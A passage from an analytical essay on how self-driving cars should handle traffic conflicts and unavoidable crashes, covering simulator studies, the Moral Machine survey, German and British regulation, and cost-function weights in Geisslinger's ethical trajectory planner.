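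In the first group, only 43% of drivers hit one pedestrian instead of five. In the second group, where steering away would have harmed nobody, only 62.5% avoided the five. The other six drivers in that group can hardly have preferred to hit five people; they failed to find or carry out the obvious escape. Many of the drivers who hit five people in the first group probably failed in the same way, so the 43% figure alone does not show that most drivers refuse to steer into a bystander.

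Their moral opinions made no visible difference either. After the drive, participants rated how strongly they agreed that vehicles should protect as many pedestrians as possible. Those who had hit the five agreed about as strongly as those who had not. According to figures that Samuel and colleagues cite, 95% of drivers can begin to respond to a suddenly visible hazard within 1.7 seconds. Drivers with two seconds may therefore have time to react but not to make a moral choice.

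Each group in the experiment had only 16 drivers, so the true share who would hit one person instead of five could be between 20% and 69%. The experimenters also told everyone to stay in the right-hand lane, which may have discouraged some drivers from leaving it. Samuel and colleagues compare their result with an earlier virtual-reality study in which 89% chose to save the greater number. Those participants had four seconds and operated a switch, so the difference may come from the task as well as the time.

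Other experiments on time pressure have had mixed results. In one that Pucci and Gagliardi review, 60 participants on a virtual mountain road had to sacrifice either themselves or a pedestrian. Those given five seconds to decide sacrificed themselves more often than those given 30. *Decision Making in Driving Moral Dilemmas*, which reports a simulator study of 31 undergraduates, suggests that habits such as turning to the right may explain some of the mixed results, especially where researchers used only one scenario. If the smaller group stands on the side to which people habitually swerve, a reflex will look like a moral choice to spare the larger group.

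### Opinions in the Moral Machine

The largest collection of opinions about such crashes comes from the Moral Machine, a website that Awad and colleagues launched in 2016. It gathered 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors answered the question "What should the self-driving car do?" in sessions of 13 dilemmas. In each dilemma, the car could stay on course or swerve, and either choice killed somebody. In one example, a car with failed brakes could stay on course and kill three elderly people who were crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill a man, a woman and a boy inside the car.

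The dilemmas varied nine features, including the number of people, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. Varying several at once let the researchers estimate each feature's average effect on the choice. The strongest preferences were for saving humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Younger characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be saved than older ones, meaning that participants favoured the young in about three choices in four.

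Nearly half a million participants also answered questions about themselves. Their choices varied little with age, sex, education, income, politics or religion, but varied more by country. Among the 130 countries with at least 100 participants, Awad and colleagues found three broad clusters, which they named Western, Eastern and Southern. Participants in the Eastern cluster, which included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, had a much weaker preference for saving the young. Those in the Southern cluster, which included Latin America, France and some places under French influence, had a stronger preference for saving the young and a much weaker preference for saving humans over pets.

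People in countries with a stronger rule of law were harsher on pedestrians who crossed illegally, and people in countries with greater economic inequality were more willing to save those of high status. These patterns suggest that the answers reflect real social attitudes, but they also show how much a preference can depend on where someone lives. One of the strongest preferences, for saving the young, conflicts with the rules of the German Ethics Commission, which prohibit distinguishing between victims by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues do not conclude that governments must follow the public, but they warn that a government that refuses to favour children will have to explain why, and should expect a backlash when a self-driving car kills a child.

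The sample was also self-selected and consisted mostly of people with internet access and an interest in driverless cars. The researchers say policymakers should not treat the results as definitive.

Even a perfect sample of opinions would not show how people drive. Visitors to the website could take as long as they liked and knew everyone's age and exactly who would die, whereas the drivers in Samuel's simulator had two seconds in fog. The website's visitors were also deciding what somebody else's car should do. In an experiment with 15 people, reviewed by Pucci and Gagliardi, participants felt more distress and responsibility when they faced a dilemma as drivers than as passengers in a self-driving car.

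Surveys and simulators appear to give more similar results than these differences suggest. *How does the method change what we measure*, a follow-up by Sütfeld's group, compared text descriptions with virtual reality in two studies of traffic dilemmas and found largely the same choices. But in an experiment on the footbridge case with 40 participants, 20% of those who read about it judged it acceptable to push the man, while 70% of those in virtual reality pushed him. For traffic dilemmas, a survey may still be a fair guide to what people would choose with a clear view and several seconds to think, but it is a poor guide to how they would react in one or two seconds.

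### Judging case by case

The best argument for leaving conflicts to a human driver's judgement is that drivers can anticipate what others will do. They use cues that nobody has listed for them, and they weigh each cue against everything else in view. A cyclist's glance over the shoulder may mean that the cyclist is about to move out, or has seen the car and will wait. Schumann and colleagues had difficulty listing such cues when they built their simulated driver. Human drivers expect many kinds of behaviour from others, and these expectations vary between cultures. The researchers included only the expectations that mattered for each scenario, such as staying in lane or giving way. They think a general version is feasible, but it would have taken much more computation.

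Drivers can also break a rule when following it would be foolish. Most of the Leeds participants who steered towards the opposite lane, which drivers should normally keep out of, avoided a crash by doing so. This is fairly modest evidence of good judgement, because they acted in an emergency and had an open space to aim for. But it shows that people can drop a strong habit within seconds without being told about the exception.

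Crash statistics are a poor test of drivers' judgement. Sütfeld and colleagues cite official figures that attribute 67% of injury accidents in Germany in 2015 to driver misconduct. Such figures leave out crashes that drivers prevented by noticing something odd and slowing down.

Drivers' judgement also varies for bad reasons. A tired driver may notice a cyclist wobbling too late, and a driver who is late for work may accept a gap they would refuse if they weren't in a hurry. These lapses affect everyone on the road more or less at random, whereas prejudice repeatedly puts the extra risk and delay on the same people.

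*Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks* (Goddard, Kahn and Adkins, 2015) describes the Portland experiment mentioned earlier, which tested for this bias in real traffic. Six trained men, three Black and three white, took turns acting as a pedestrian waiting to cross. Observers counted the cars that passed before one stopped and timed the wait. Twice as many cars passed the Black pedestrians, who also waited longer. These results come from 88 crossings and 173 drivers.

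The experiment used only six pedestrians, and small differences in how the men stood or looked at drivers could have affected the result, although training should have reduced them. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Racial Bias Extends to the Crosswalk*, the researchers caution that they cannot identify the source of the bias because they did not question or test the drivers. Their paper *Racial Discrimination at the Crosswalks* (2015) suggests that hidden attitudes have the most influence on fast decisions made among distractions, and deciding whether to stop for a pedestrian is often such a decision.

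Experience is unlikely to correct this kind of bias. A driver who fails to stop usually has an innocent explanation, such as a car close behind or a pedestrian who seemed in no hurry, and the pedestrian is out of sight within seconds. Observers found the pattern only by standing at the kerb and comparing the behaviour of many drivers towards different people.

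## Whether a driver's judgement can be written down in advance

Developers who want a planner to drive like a good human driver have to describe good driving in advance. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) concluded that this is possible for some conflicts but not for the gravest ones. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, chaired the Commission, and its members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. Its report contains 20 rules, of which rules 7, 8 and 9 bear most directly on crashes that a car can no longer avoid.

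### Three rules for unavoidable crashes

Rule 7 puts human life first. If a car can prevent injury to a person by damaging property or harming an animal, it must do so, as far as the technology allows.

The Commission itself described two cases in which this priority could go wrong. The damaged property might be a road tanker that spills its oil, or equipment whose loss cuts off power to a large city. Either could injure more people than the car had avoided injuring. To apply the rule properly, a planner would have to predict these later injuries, which it cannot yet do. The Commission still kept the rule, because a simple priority is technically feasible and offers the greatest reduction in accidents in most cases. That is a reasonable defence of a rule for a fleet, even though the rule will sometimes give the wrong answer.

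Rule 8 concerns genuine dilemmas, such as a choice between one human life and another. The Commission held that these depend on the actual situation, including unpredictable behaviour by the people in it, so nobody can standardise them or program a response that is beyond ethical question.

The Commission's example is a car on a hillside road with several children playing ahead. A human driver could go over the cliff or drive towards the children, and would personally decide whether to accept death. A programmer would make that decision from outside, in general terms and without seeing the road or the children, though it may agree with what most people think right. The Commission also feared that a state which prescribed the correct answer would be paternalistic.

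Rule 9 forbids distinguishing between people by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental condition. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, although under the rule general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". People who take part in creating traffic risks must not sacrifice people who do not. The ban on using personal features is the easiest part to put into software, because developers can comply by never giving the planner data on those features, such as an estimate of someone's age.

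### A verdict on one case

Lawyers call a judgement ex ante if it is made before the event, for all cases of a kind, and ex post if it is made afterwards, about one known case. The Commission's argument for rule 8 depends on this difference.

German criminal courts decide separately whether an act was unlawful and whether the person who did it was culpable. Suppose a driver whose child is in the car swerves away from an oncoming lorry and kills a pedestrian. A court may find the killing unlawful, because the pedestrian had as much right to live as the child, and still excuse the driver, because hardly anyone could have acted differently. The excuse depends on the driver's fear, the time available and the tie between parent and child, all of which the court examines afterwards. A developer who programmed cars to swerve in such cases would be instructing them to do something that a court may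 excuse only because of human weakness.

The programmer could not easily claim the same excuse. Mitsch (2018), in *Probleme der Kollisionsfälle beim autonomen Fahren*, points out that the emergency defence requires a present danger, and that there is none while the programmer is at work. The programmer may even be creating a danger for the people whom the car will later hit.

The same caution applies to older legal thought experiments. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, recalls a case that the German jurist Josef Kohler invented in 1915, in which a car cannot stop in time and will kill somebody whether it goes straight on, left or right. Kohler asked whether a court could punish the driver for steering towards one of the possible victims, and answered "certainly not". As Kirchmair argues, this does not mean that lawmakers should have cars programmed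 to steer the same way, because Kohler was asking only about punishing one driver.

These are good reasons not to copy court verdicts into software, but developers still have to decide, because the car on the hillside road will do something either way. Rule 8 is therefore a better argument for modesty about any program for such cases than for having no program. It also makes a practical proposal that receives less attention, that an independent public agency should study crashes systematically and process the lessons. Judgements made after crashes could then improve the next rule written in advance, much as courts build general principles from single cases.

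### Counting victims before anyone knows who they are

The Commission tolerated rules that reduce the number of injuries, but it had to reconcile this with a 2006 judgment of Germany's Constitutional Court. The court had struck down a law that allowed the state to shoot down hijacked aircraft, because the state would be using the innocent people on board merely as a means to save others.

The Ethics Commission saw a difference when a developer writes the software, because nobody can yet tell who the victims will be. The Commission compared this with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but lowers the risk for everyone. Before anyone can identify those few, vaccination is in their interest too. Programming cars to minimise the number of victims could be justified in the same way, provided that it reduced every road user's risk equally.

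This condition is hard to meet. As an invented example, suppose that in certain emergencies either two people or one must die. If cars always stay in their lane, they kill the pair in half of these emergencies and the lone person in the other half, so anyone involved has a 50% chance of dying. If cars always spare the pair, a person with probability p of being in the pair dies with probability 1 − p.

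| Person | p | Risk if cars stay in lane | Risk if cars spare the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely to be any of the three | 2/3 | 50% | 33% |
| Cyclist who usually rides alone | 1/10 | 50% | 90% |

The rule saves lives overall, but it helps only people who would be in the pair more than half the time. A vaccine would be much harder to defend if it protected families by making people who live alone ill.

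An instruction to minimise the number of victims also does not settle whether a car may put one person at much greater risk to reduce the expected number of deaths slightly. *Tod durch Algorithmus* (von Ungern-Sternberg, 2019) describes a car that can stay in its lane, where three pedestrians are in danger, or turn onto the pavement, where one pedestrian would have an 85% chance of injury and a 55% chance of death. It leaves the risk to each of the three unspecified. If each had a 20% chance of dying, the expected number of deaths would be 0.6 in the lane and 0.55 on the pavement. A planner that minimised expected deaths would turn, which would reduce the expected total by 0.05 but nearly triple the highest risk that any one person faced.

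The Commission drew back from the vaccination argument in the next paragraph of its report, where it denied that a car may sacrifice one person to save several and called killing or seriously injuring people with self-driving cars wrong without exception. It allowed that the answer might be different if several people were already in imminent danger and the only question was how many to save. Its members could not agree on that case and recommended further study.

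Kirchmair finds these passages confusing, with some reason. They may be partly compatible if general programming means measures such as braking earlier, which spare some people without steering the car at anyone else. But the Commission's wording also covers choosing the "lowest possible number of persons injured or killed", and a planner could achieve that by steering at the smaller group.

### Rules, standards and particular cases

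The tanker in the Commission's report illustrates a general problem with rules. In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), the philosopher Frederick Schauer explains that a rule picks out a simple feature that usually goes with some good or harm, so it covers some cases it shouldn't and misses others it should cover. The rule against crossing a solid line in the middle of the road is meant to prevent head-on collisions, but it also stops a driver from passing a broken-down van on a straight, empty road. It still allows passing where the line is broken but a dip in the road hides an oncoming car.

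Some drivers would misjudge when it is safe to cross the line if the rule left that decision to them. Schauer argues that following a rule can produce fewer mistakes overall than letting people decide when to depart from it, and that a rule also makes behaviour predictable. The strength of this argument depends on who would otherwise decide, and it is strong for tired drivers in a hurry. For a planner that could reliably measure the length of clear road, it would make more sense to add an exception for the broken-down van, though someone would still have to think of the exception and test it.

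Lawmakers could also give drivers a standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", instead of a rule such as "do not exceed 50 kilometres an hour". In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide a rule's content before people act, while courts decide much of a standard's content afterwards. Rules cost more to make but less to apply, so they are better suited to situations that occur often. As an invented example, if working out a good rule for passing cyclists costs £1 million and judging a single pass on its merits costs £100, the rule becomes cheaper after 10,000 passes. A fleet that passes a million cyclists a day would reach that number in about a quarter of an hour.

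Kaplow's reasoning supports using a standard for unusual events, such as a carnival procession coming the wrong way down a one-way street. A human driver can follow an instruction to take reasonable care in these cases. But a self-driving car's planner needs exact figures, so when lawmakers set a standard for a fleet, the developer has to write the rule, which a court or regulator may examine later.

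In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), the philosopher Jonathan Dancy defends particularism, the view that moral judgement does not depend on a supply of general principles. Particularists hold that a feature that counts in favour of an action in one case may count for nothing, or even against it, in another, so no finite list of principles can capture what someone with good judgement sees. For example, if stopping would encourage a pedestrian to cross, that is a reason to stop on a narrow street. On a road with two lanes in each direction, it may be a reason not to stop, because a driver in the next lane may not see the pedestrian step out from in front of the stopped car.

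A defender of principles would reply that the pedestrian's safety matters in the same way on both roads, and that only the means of protecting it differs. A developer could write "do not invite anyone to cross in front of a lane you cannot see". Dancy could then describe a case in which this rule fails, perhaps because the pedestrian is running from a fire. The defender could probably never finish the list of such rules, but a planner probably doesn't need a complete one. It needs to handle common cases well and respond cautiously when it detects something strange.

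Particularism does not show that a machine cannot judge. Dancy's claim is about principles that people could state, whereas a planner trained on examples can respond differently to the same feature in different surroundings, well or badly, without anyone having stated a principle.

### What German law settles

Germany turned part of the Commission's report into law in 2021. Under section 1e(2) of the amended Road Traffic Act, a car with an autonomous driving function must have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

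- It aims to avoid and reduce harm.
- If harm to one legally protected interest or another is unavoidable, it takes account of their importance and gives human life the highest priority.
- If danger to one human life or another is unavoidable, it does not weigh people further by their personal features.

The last two conditions follow rule 7 and the first part of rule 9. The ban on offsetting victims is missing, and so is any duty to save the greater number. In the bill, printed as the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the government reasoned that any assessment of particular dilemmas in advance would probably be incomplete, and that a general provision was a better framework for programming.

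A year later, an ordinance, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), added detail. If a car can save its occupants' lives only by endangering the lives of people outside, it must not rank the protection of those people below that of its occupants. This rules out the policy that the Mercedes representative had announced in Paris. When giving way, a car must keep a calculated time to impact of more than three seconds from whoever has priority. Three seconds is about 42 metres if the other vehicle is approaching at a steady 50 kilometres an hour. A manufacturer may depart from the three-second figure if it justifies the departure and documents it with a systematic safety assessment. The provision combines a rule for ordinary cases with a standard for exceptions.

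German law leaves some exceptions to case-by-case human judgement when there is time for it. If a car could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must put itself into a minimal risk condition and suggest a manoeuvre to a technical supervisor, a person who may be far away. The Deutscher Bundestag paper gives the examples of driving round a crashed vehicle on the wrong side of the road and passing a traffic light that is stuck on red. The supervisor can approve the manoeuvre, but the car must refuse one that the supervisor has specified if it would endanger anybody. The government expected such cases to arise mostly when the car was already standing safely. The car's planner must deal with sudden problems by itself, including those where a driver would have had to act by reflex.

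Kirchmair criticises the Act for leaving real dilemmas largely unregulated. If a car must hit either five people or one, and personal features play no part, the Act leaves the decision to the car's maker. Kirchmair argues that the state cannot avoid responsibility for deaths in either group, because Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights obliges it to protect life. If the state forbids cars to turn towards the one person, it lets five people die when it could have saved them. If it requires cars to turn, it shares responsibility for the one person's death. Kirchmair thinks the duty to protect life may favour saving the larger group, even when people in the smaller group will almost certainly die.

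Some of the support for this view comes from surveys in which most people prefer to save the greater number. A later book by Kirchmair and Norbert Paulo reports that 81.6% of participants in one study still chose to save more lives when they could also choose to treat both groups equally. According to Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, the study's supplementary data appear to show the reverse, with 81.6% choosing equal treatment and only 17.9% choosing to save more lives. If Hölzer is right, the apparent consensus depends heavily on whether researchers offer equal treatment as an option.

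Hölzer, who works for Mercedes-Benz but wrote the article as a doctoral researcher, would make braking the default in a crash, because swerving adds risks that the car cannot estimate well. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping comes close to this. It permits evasive steering only if three conditions hold:

- Steering is at least as safe as braking for the occupants and other road users.
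- It does not cause a collision with anyone in the car's predicted path.
- It does not force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard.

These conditions would usually prevent a car from turning towards the one person to save the five.

Kirchmair is right that the Act does not settle the choice between five people and one, though a provision about it would probably affect very few crashes. The vagueness of "avoid and reduce harm" matters more often, in ordinary driving. Kirchmair criticises this vagueness too, arguing that lawmakers have to put numbers in the law if it is to guide software. German traffic law already does this in part for the car behind the cyclist, since drivers must leave at least 1.5 metres when passing a cyclist in a built-up area and 2 metres elsewhere. But no figure limits the risk the planner may impose on an oncoming driver to leave that gap.

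### The careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to frame its safety principles so that self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and road safety improves overall. The phrase comes from the law on human driving. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains that it is the legal benchmark for judging whether a person is driving safely. A court normally applies it after the event, to a single instance of driving whose circumstances it can examine.

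Under the new Act, the transport secretary must apply it before a vehicle goes into service, using a statement of safety principles. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation published in June, proposes ten draft principles. Self-driving vehicles should, among other things, obey traffic laws and the Highway Code, respond to hazards early, behave predictably and take particular care around people such as cyclists. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) expected the final statement to go before Parliament in 2027.

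An earlier call for evidence had produced no clear definition of careful and competent driving. People in six public workshops moderately supported this standard but found the phrase somewhat ambiguous. They described such driving by what the driver does, such as anticipating hazards and choosing a suitable speed, and seldom by its results. The government also based its principles on behaviour that it can test. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach, modelled on a driver good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

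The Department for Transport considered and rejected a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. One reason was that British trials will be too small to show whether a vehicle meets it. Suppose careful drivers have one serious collision in every 10 million miles. A trial fleet that was equally safe would have a 90% chance of driving a million miles without one, and a fleet that was twice as dangerous would have an 82% chance. A million miles without a serious collision would therefore barely help to distinguish the two fleets.

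But observing behaviour has a similar weakness. An examiner can see whether a car passes a cyclist smoothly and leaves a sensible gap, but not whether that way of passing injures one cyclist in 500,000 or one in 3 million. The department expects vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers to be as safe as those drivers collectively. This is plausible for errors an examiner would notice, but less certain for small risks that add up over very many journeys.

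The standard is also of little help in a dilemma, where careful and competent drivers might disagree or have no time to choose. The draft adds that vehicles should minimise the potential for harm when safety risks occur and avoid any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. The second requirement would count against a planner that protected the car's occupants by exposing cyclists to much more danger. But the draft does not specify how large an increase is disproportionate, and it has no counterpart to the German provisions on personal features or on people inside and outside the car.

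An assessor can use the "careful and competent" standard to reject a planner that drives badly, but a developer cannot derive a passing distance from the standard alone. The Highway Code supplies some of the missing figures. It advises drivers to leave at least 1.5 metres when overtaking a cyclist at up to 30 miles an hour, and more space at higher speeds. For overtaking at 40 miles an hour, the developer has to decide how much more space to leave, build a planner that does so, and then find out whether the transport secretary accepts it.

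## Trade-offs written as weights

A developer who must decide how much room to leave a cyclist at 40 miles an hour could write a distance into the software. Many planners instead arrive at one by giving every trajectory an overall score. Engineers call the formula for this score a cost function, and it usually takes the form of a weighted sum:

J = w₁·c₁ + w₂·c₂ + … + wₙ·cₙ

Each c measures a quantity that the trajectory should keep low, such as expected injuries, seconds of delay or harsh braking. Each w is the weight on one unit of that quantity, and the planner chooses the trajectory with the lowest J.

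Any two weights imply an exchange rate between the quantities they multiply. If c₁ rises by one unit, c₂ must fall by w₁/w₂ units to keep J the same. The planner's choices depend only on the ratios between weights, so multiplying every weight by ten doesn't change them. Developers may have settled on their weights because the car then drove smoothly, without thinking of trading injuries for time, but the weights still set the rate at which the planner trades them.

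### The price of a second

For the car behind the cyclist, a simple cost function adds up the injuries to all three people and the delay:

cost = injuries per million manoeuvres + a × seconds of delay

The weight on injuries is 1, so a is the exchange rate. With the invented figures used earlier, the total penalty is 0.2 + 20a for waiting, 1.3 + 2a for passing wide and 2.1 for passing close.

| Value of a | Waiting behind | Passing wide | Passing close | Planner's choice |
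|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.6 | 1.34 | 2.1 | Waiting |
| 0.2 | 4.2 | 1.7 | 2.1 | Passing wide |
| 0.5 | 10.2 | 2.3 | 2.1 | Passing close |

Waiting has the lowest total when a is below about 0.061, the value at which 0.2 + 20a equals 1.3 + 2a. The wide pass has the lowest total from there up to 0.4, and the close pass has the lowest above 0.4.

These thresholds are easier to judge as lengths of time. When a is 0.061, a second of delay counts as much as 0.061 millionths of an injury, so one injury counts as much as 16.4 million seconds of delay, or about 189 days. When a is 0.4, one injury counts as much as 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The planner therefore waits if its weights count an injury as more than 189 days of delay, passes wide if they count it as between 29 and 189 days, and passes close if they count it as less than 29 days.

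A regulator who knew the planner's risk estimates and saw it always pass wide could also work backwards and conclude that its weights equate an injury with between 29 and 189 days of delay.

A weighted sum can miss a sensible compromise. If heavier traffic made the wide pass take 12 seconds instead of 2, it would still be much safer than the close pass and quicker than waiting, but no value of a would select it. The planner would wait if a were below 0.095 and pass close if it were above. It would never choose a wide pass that takes more than about 8.4 seconds, because some mixture of waiting and passing close would then be both safer and quicker, although a car can't carry out a mixture.

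The exchange rate is constant only if each term grows in proportion to what it measures. Developers often square a term so that large deviations count for more. If the planner squared the delay, the twentieth second would add 39 times as much to the penalty as the first, so avoiding a long wait would justify far more risk per second saved than avoiding a short one.

### Risk for each road user

Many cost functions represent safety by a physical quantity such as the distance to the nearest object. The planner in *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2023) instead estimates the risk to each person and weighs those risks by stated ethical principles. It sorts candidate trajectories into four levels, from worst to best: physically impossible, predicted to collide, above a maximum acceptable risk, and valid. It scores only the candidates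 in the best level that contains any.

The risk to each road user is

R = p · H

where p is the probability of a collision and H is the harm to that person if it happens, on a scale from 0 to 1. A neural network predicts where the others will be, as a bell-shaped spread around the most likely position. The planner gets p by calculating how much of that spread its own car would overlap. It gets H from two formulas:

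Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) · √(v_A² + v_B² − 2·v_A·v_B·cos α)

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁·Δv − c_area))

In the first, m and v are the masses and speeds of the two parties, α is the angle between their directions, and Δv_A is the sudden change in A's speed. If a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour hits a cyclist from behind who is travelling at 15 kilometres an hour, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kilograms, the cyclist's speed changes by 33 kilometres an hour and the car's by 2.

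The second formula turns that change into the probability of a serious injury, using constants that the researchers fitted to US crash records. They fitted one set for people in vehicles and another for people without that protection, so the formula gives a cyclist a higher harm than a car occupant for the same change in speed. It also takes into account the area of impact, but not age or sex, in line with the German rules on personal features. The planner takes the highest value of p · H along the trajectory as each person's risk, rather than the sum, because the chances of hitting the same person at successive moments overlap.

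### Five principles

Geisslinger and colleagues put four ethical principles into the cost function and use a fifth as a limit. With n road users, the principles are:

- Minimising total risk, which they call the Bayes principle: J_B = ΣRᵢ / n, the average risk.
- Equal treatment: J_E = Σ|Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (number of pairs), the average difference between two people's risks.
- Priority for the worst-off, or maximin: J_M = (largest Hᵢ)^γ, where γ is at least 1. This term looks at the greatest possible harm and ignores its probability.
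- Responsibility: J_R = Σrᵢ·Rᵢ, where rᵢ runs from 0 to just below 1 and is higher for people who helped to create the danger.
- Maximum acceptable risk: the planner rejects any trajectory whose risk exceeds R_max, as long as it has an alternative.

The risk part of the cost is then

J_risk = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − w_B·J_R

To this the planner adds costs for comfort and for slow progress. If no trajectory is valid, it drops both and considers risk alone.

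Geisslinger's dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), develops the planner further and explains why no single principle is enough. A planner that only minimised total risk would give one person a 50% chance of the worst possible harm to spare two people a 50% chance of a harm of 0.6. A planner that only followed equal treatment would choose certain, maximal harm for two people over a 10% chance of slight harm to one of them, because the first option treats them equally. A planner that only followed maximin would accept certain harms of 0.6 and 0.5 to avoid a 50% chance of something worse.

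The responsibility term makes the planner give less weight to the risk to people at fault, such as a cyclist who runs a red light. All motorised road users also get a small r however well they drive, because their mass and speed bring danger into traffic. Geisslinger acknowledges that the idea is open to abuse, since a large enough subtraction would reward the planner for endangering the person at fault. The formula in a 2022 preprint by Geisslinger and colleagues has this flaw. It divides J_B by the number of road users, n, but does not divide J_R, so with three road users and an r of 0.5, a person's risk enters the sum as R/3 − R/2, which is negative. The dissertation divides both by n, so the person's risk counts for (1 − r)·R/n, which can shrink but never become negative. Even the corrected term requires facts that a car seldom has, such as whether a pedestrian ran into the road out of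 carelessness or to escape an attacker.

The terms can be applied to the cyclist example. Three people form three pairs, so both averages divide by three, and the plain sums give the same ranking.

| Option | Total risk | Highest individual risk | Sum of differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting behind | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Passing wide | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Passing close | 2.1 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Passing wide on a faster road | 3.3 | 1.5 | 2.4 |

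On the original road, waiting comes first on all three measures, the wide pass second and the close pass last, so their weights make no difference. The weights matter on the faster road imagined earlier, where the wide pass is more dangerous for the people in both cars. If the delay is long enough to rule out waiting there, the close pass is better on total risk and the wide pass is better on the other two measures.

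The column for the highest individual risk uses "worst-off" in its ordinary sense. The planner's own maximin term is based on harm alone, so it can rank the options differently. If a head-on collision would cause more harm than knocking down the cyclist, the wide pass ranks last under that term, however unlikely the collision is.

### Where the weights came from

In the published simulations, Geisslinger and colleagues weighted all the principles equally, but only as an example. They wanted the final weights to come from a social consensus. In the dissertation, Geisslinger tried to find these weights with an online survey, which 273 people completed. Geisslinger excluded anyone who had answered a question in under two seconds, which left 247 people, most of them young men and a large share of them German.

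Each of nine questions offered two ways of distributing risk between two strangers. In one question, the first option gave one person an 80% chance of a harm of 0.6 and left the other safe. The second gave one person a 70% chance of a harm of 0.4 and the other a 20% chance of a harm of 1.0. The total risk is 0.48 in both. The gap between the two people's risks is 0.4 larger in the first option, but the greatest harm is 0.4 smaller, so anyone who chooses it must give the greatest harm more weight than equality. Each answer gives one such inequality between the weights, and a program finds the weights that satisfy all nine or come closest.

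The average weights were 0.53 for total risk, 0.35 for the greatest harm and 0.12 for equality. The three principles could reproduce all nine answers for 80.6% of participants, compared with about 7% if people had answered at random. This is good evidence that most participants answered consistently, but every question was based on the same three principles, so the survey was very unlikely to reveal a fourth.

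The choice of weights can reverse a decision. On the faster road, if we leave out the greatest-harm term, the wide pass has a lower weighted sum than the close one only when the weight on equality is more than three-quarters of the weight on total risk. The car therefore crosses the centre line with equal weights, but passes close to the cyclist with the survey's weights, which don't meet that condition.

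Participants also disagreed widely, and the weights they each gave to the greatest harm ranged over about 85 percentage points. Geisslinger acknowledges that an average of such answers is a compromise, not a consensus, and suggests asking people which settings they would find acceptable instead of which they prefer.

The survey's weights probably also mean something different inside the car. Participants compared harms with probabilities such as 20% or 80%, whereas collision probabilities in traffic are usually tiny. A term that ignores probability would then far outweigh the others, so the exponent γ scales it down. Geisslinger chose γ by experiment, and γ affects the exchange rate as much as the 0.35 does.

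The survey set the weights of the principles relative to one another, but it left out time and did not ask participants how many days of delay an injury is worth. German law gives no figure either. Geisslinger set the weight of risk relative to speed by experiment, as part of a basic planner, and kept it fixed. For the car behind the cyclist, that weight corresponds to a, which determines whether the car waits or passes.

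### Two thousand simulated scenarios

Geisslinger tested the planner with the survey's weights in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic situations for testing planners. Some are recordings of real traffic, and others were invented to be difficult. The comparison versions were a selfish one that minimised only the risk to its own car, a standard one with no risk term, and three that each used a single principle. The table gives the total harm from all simulated collisions, on the scale where 1 is the worst possible harm to one road user.

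| Planner | Own car | All other road users | Pedestrians and cyclists among them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Ethical, survey weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Greatest harm only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

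Most of the improvement came from counting risk at all. Even the selfish planner cut harm to other people by 60%, because avoiding a collision to protect itself also protects the other party. The ethical planner's total was only 0.33 lower than the selfish planner's, or a third of one worst-case injury across 2,000 scenarios.

The distribution of harm changed more. Pedestrians and cyclists suffered 56% less harm under the ethical planner than under the selfish one, a drop of 1.91. Geisslinger describes this as a shift of harm from vulnerable road users to the self-driving car, but harm rose more for people in other vehicles (by 1.07) than for the car's own occupants (by 0.51).

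The mixture of principles did no better overall than minimising total risk alone. It reduced harm to pedestrians and cyclists by a further 0.08 but raised total harm by 0.31, and both differences are too small to mean much. The greatest-harm term used alone caused almost as much harm as ignoring risk. These results give reasonable support for including other people's risk in the cost function, but very little for any particular set of weights among the principles.

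Adding the maximum acceptable risk had a larger effect than the choice between the ethical and selfish weights. With a limit of one in 100,000, the ethical planner's total harm fell from 15.21 to 12.00. In a separate example, the car follows a slow scooter on a rural road with trucks coming the other way. Without a limit, the car overtakes because the penalty for slow progress grows as its speed falls further below the target. With a limit of one in ten million, the planner rejects every overtaking trajectory and the car stays behind the scooter.

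Someone watching the car would probably not notice which weights it used. Geisslinger found that the selfish and ethical planners chose nearly the same path in most individual scenes, and that differences emerged only over many scenarios.

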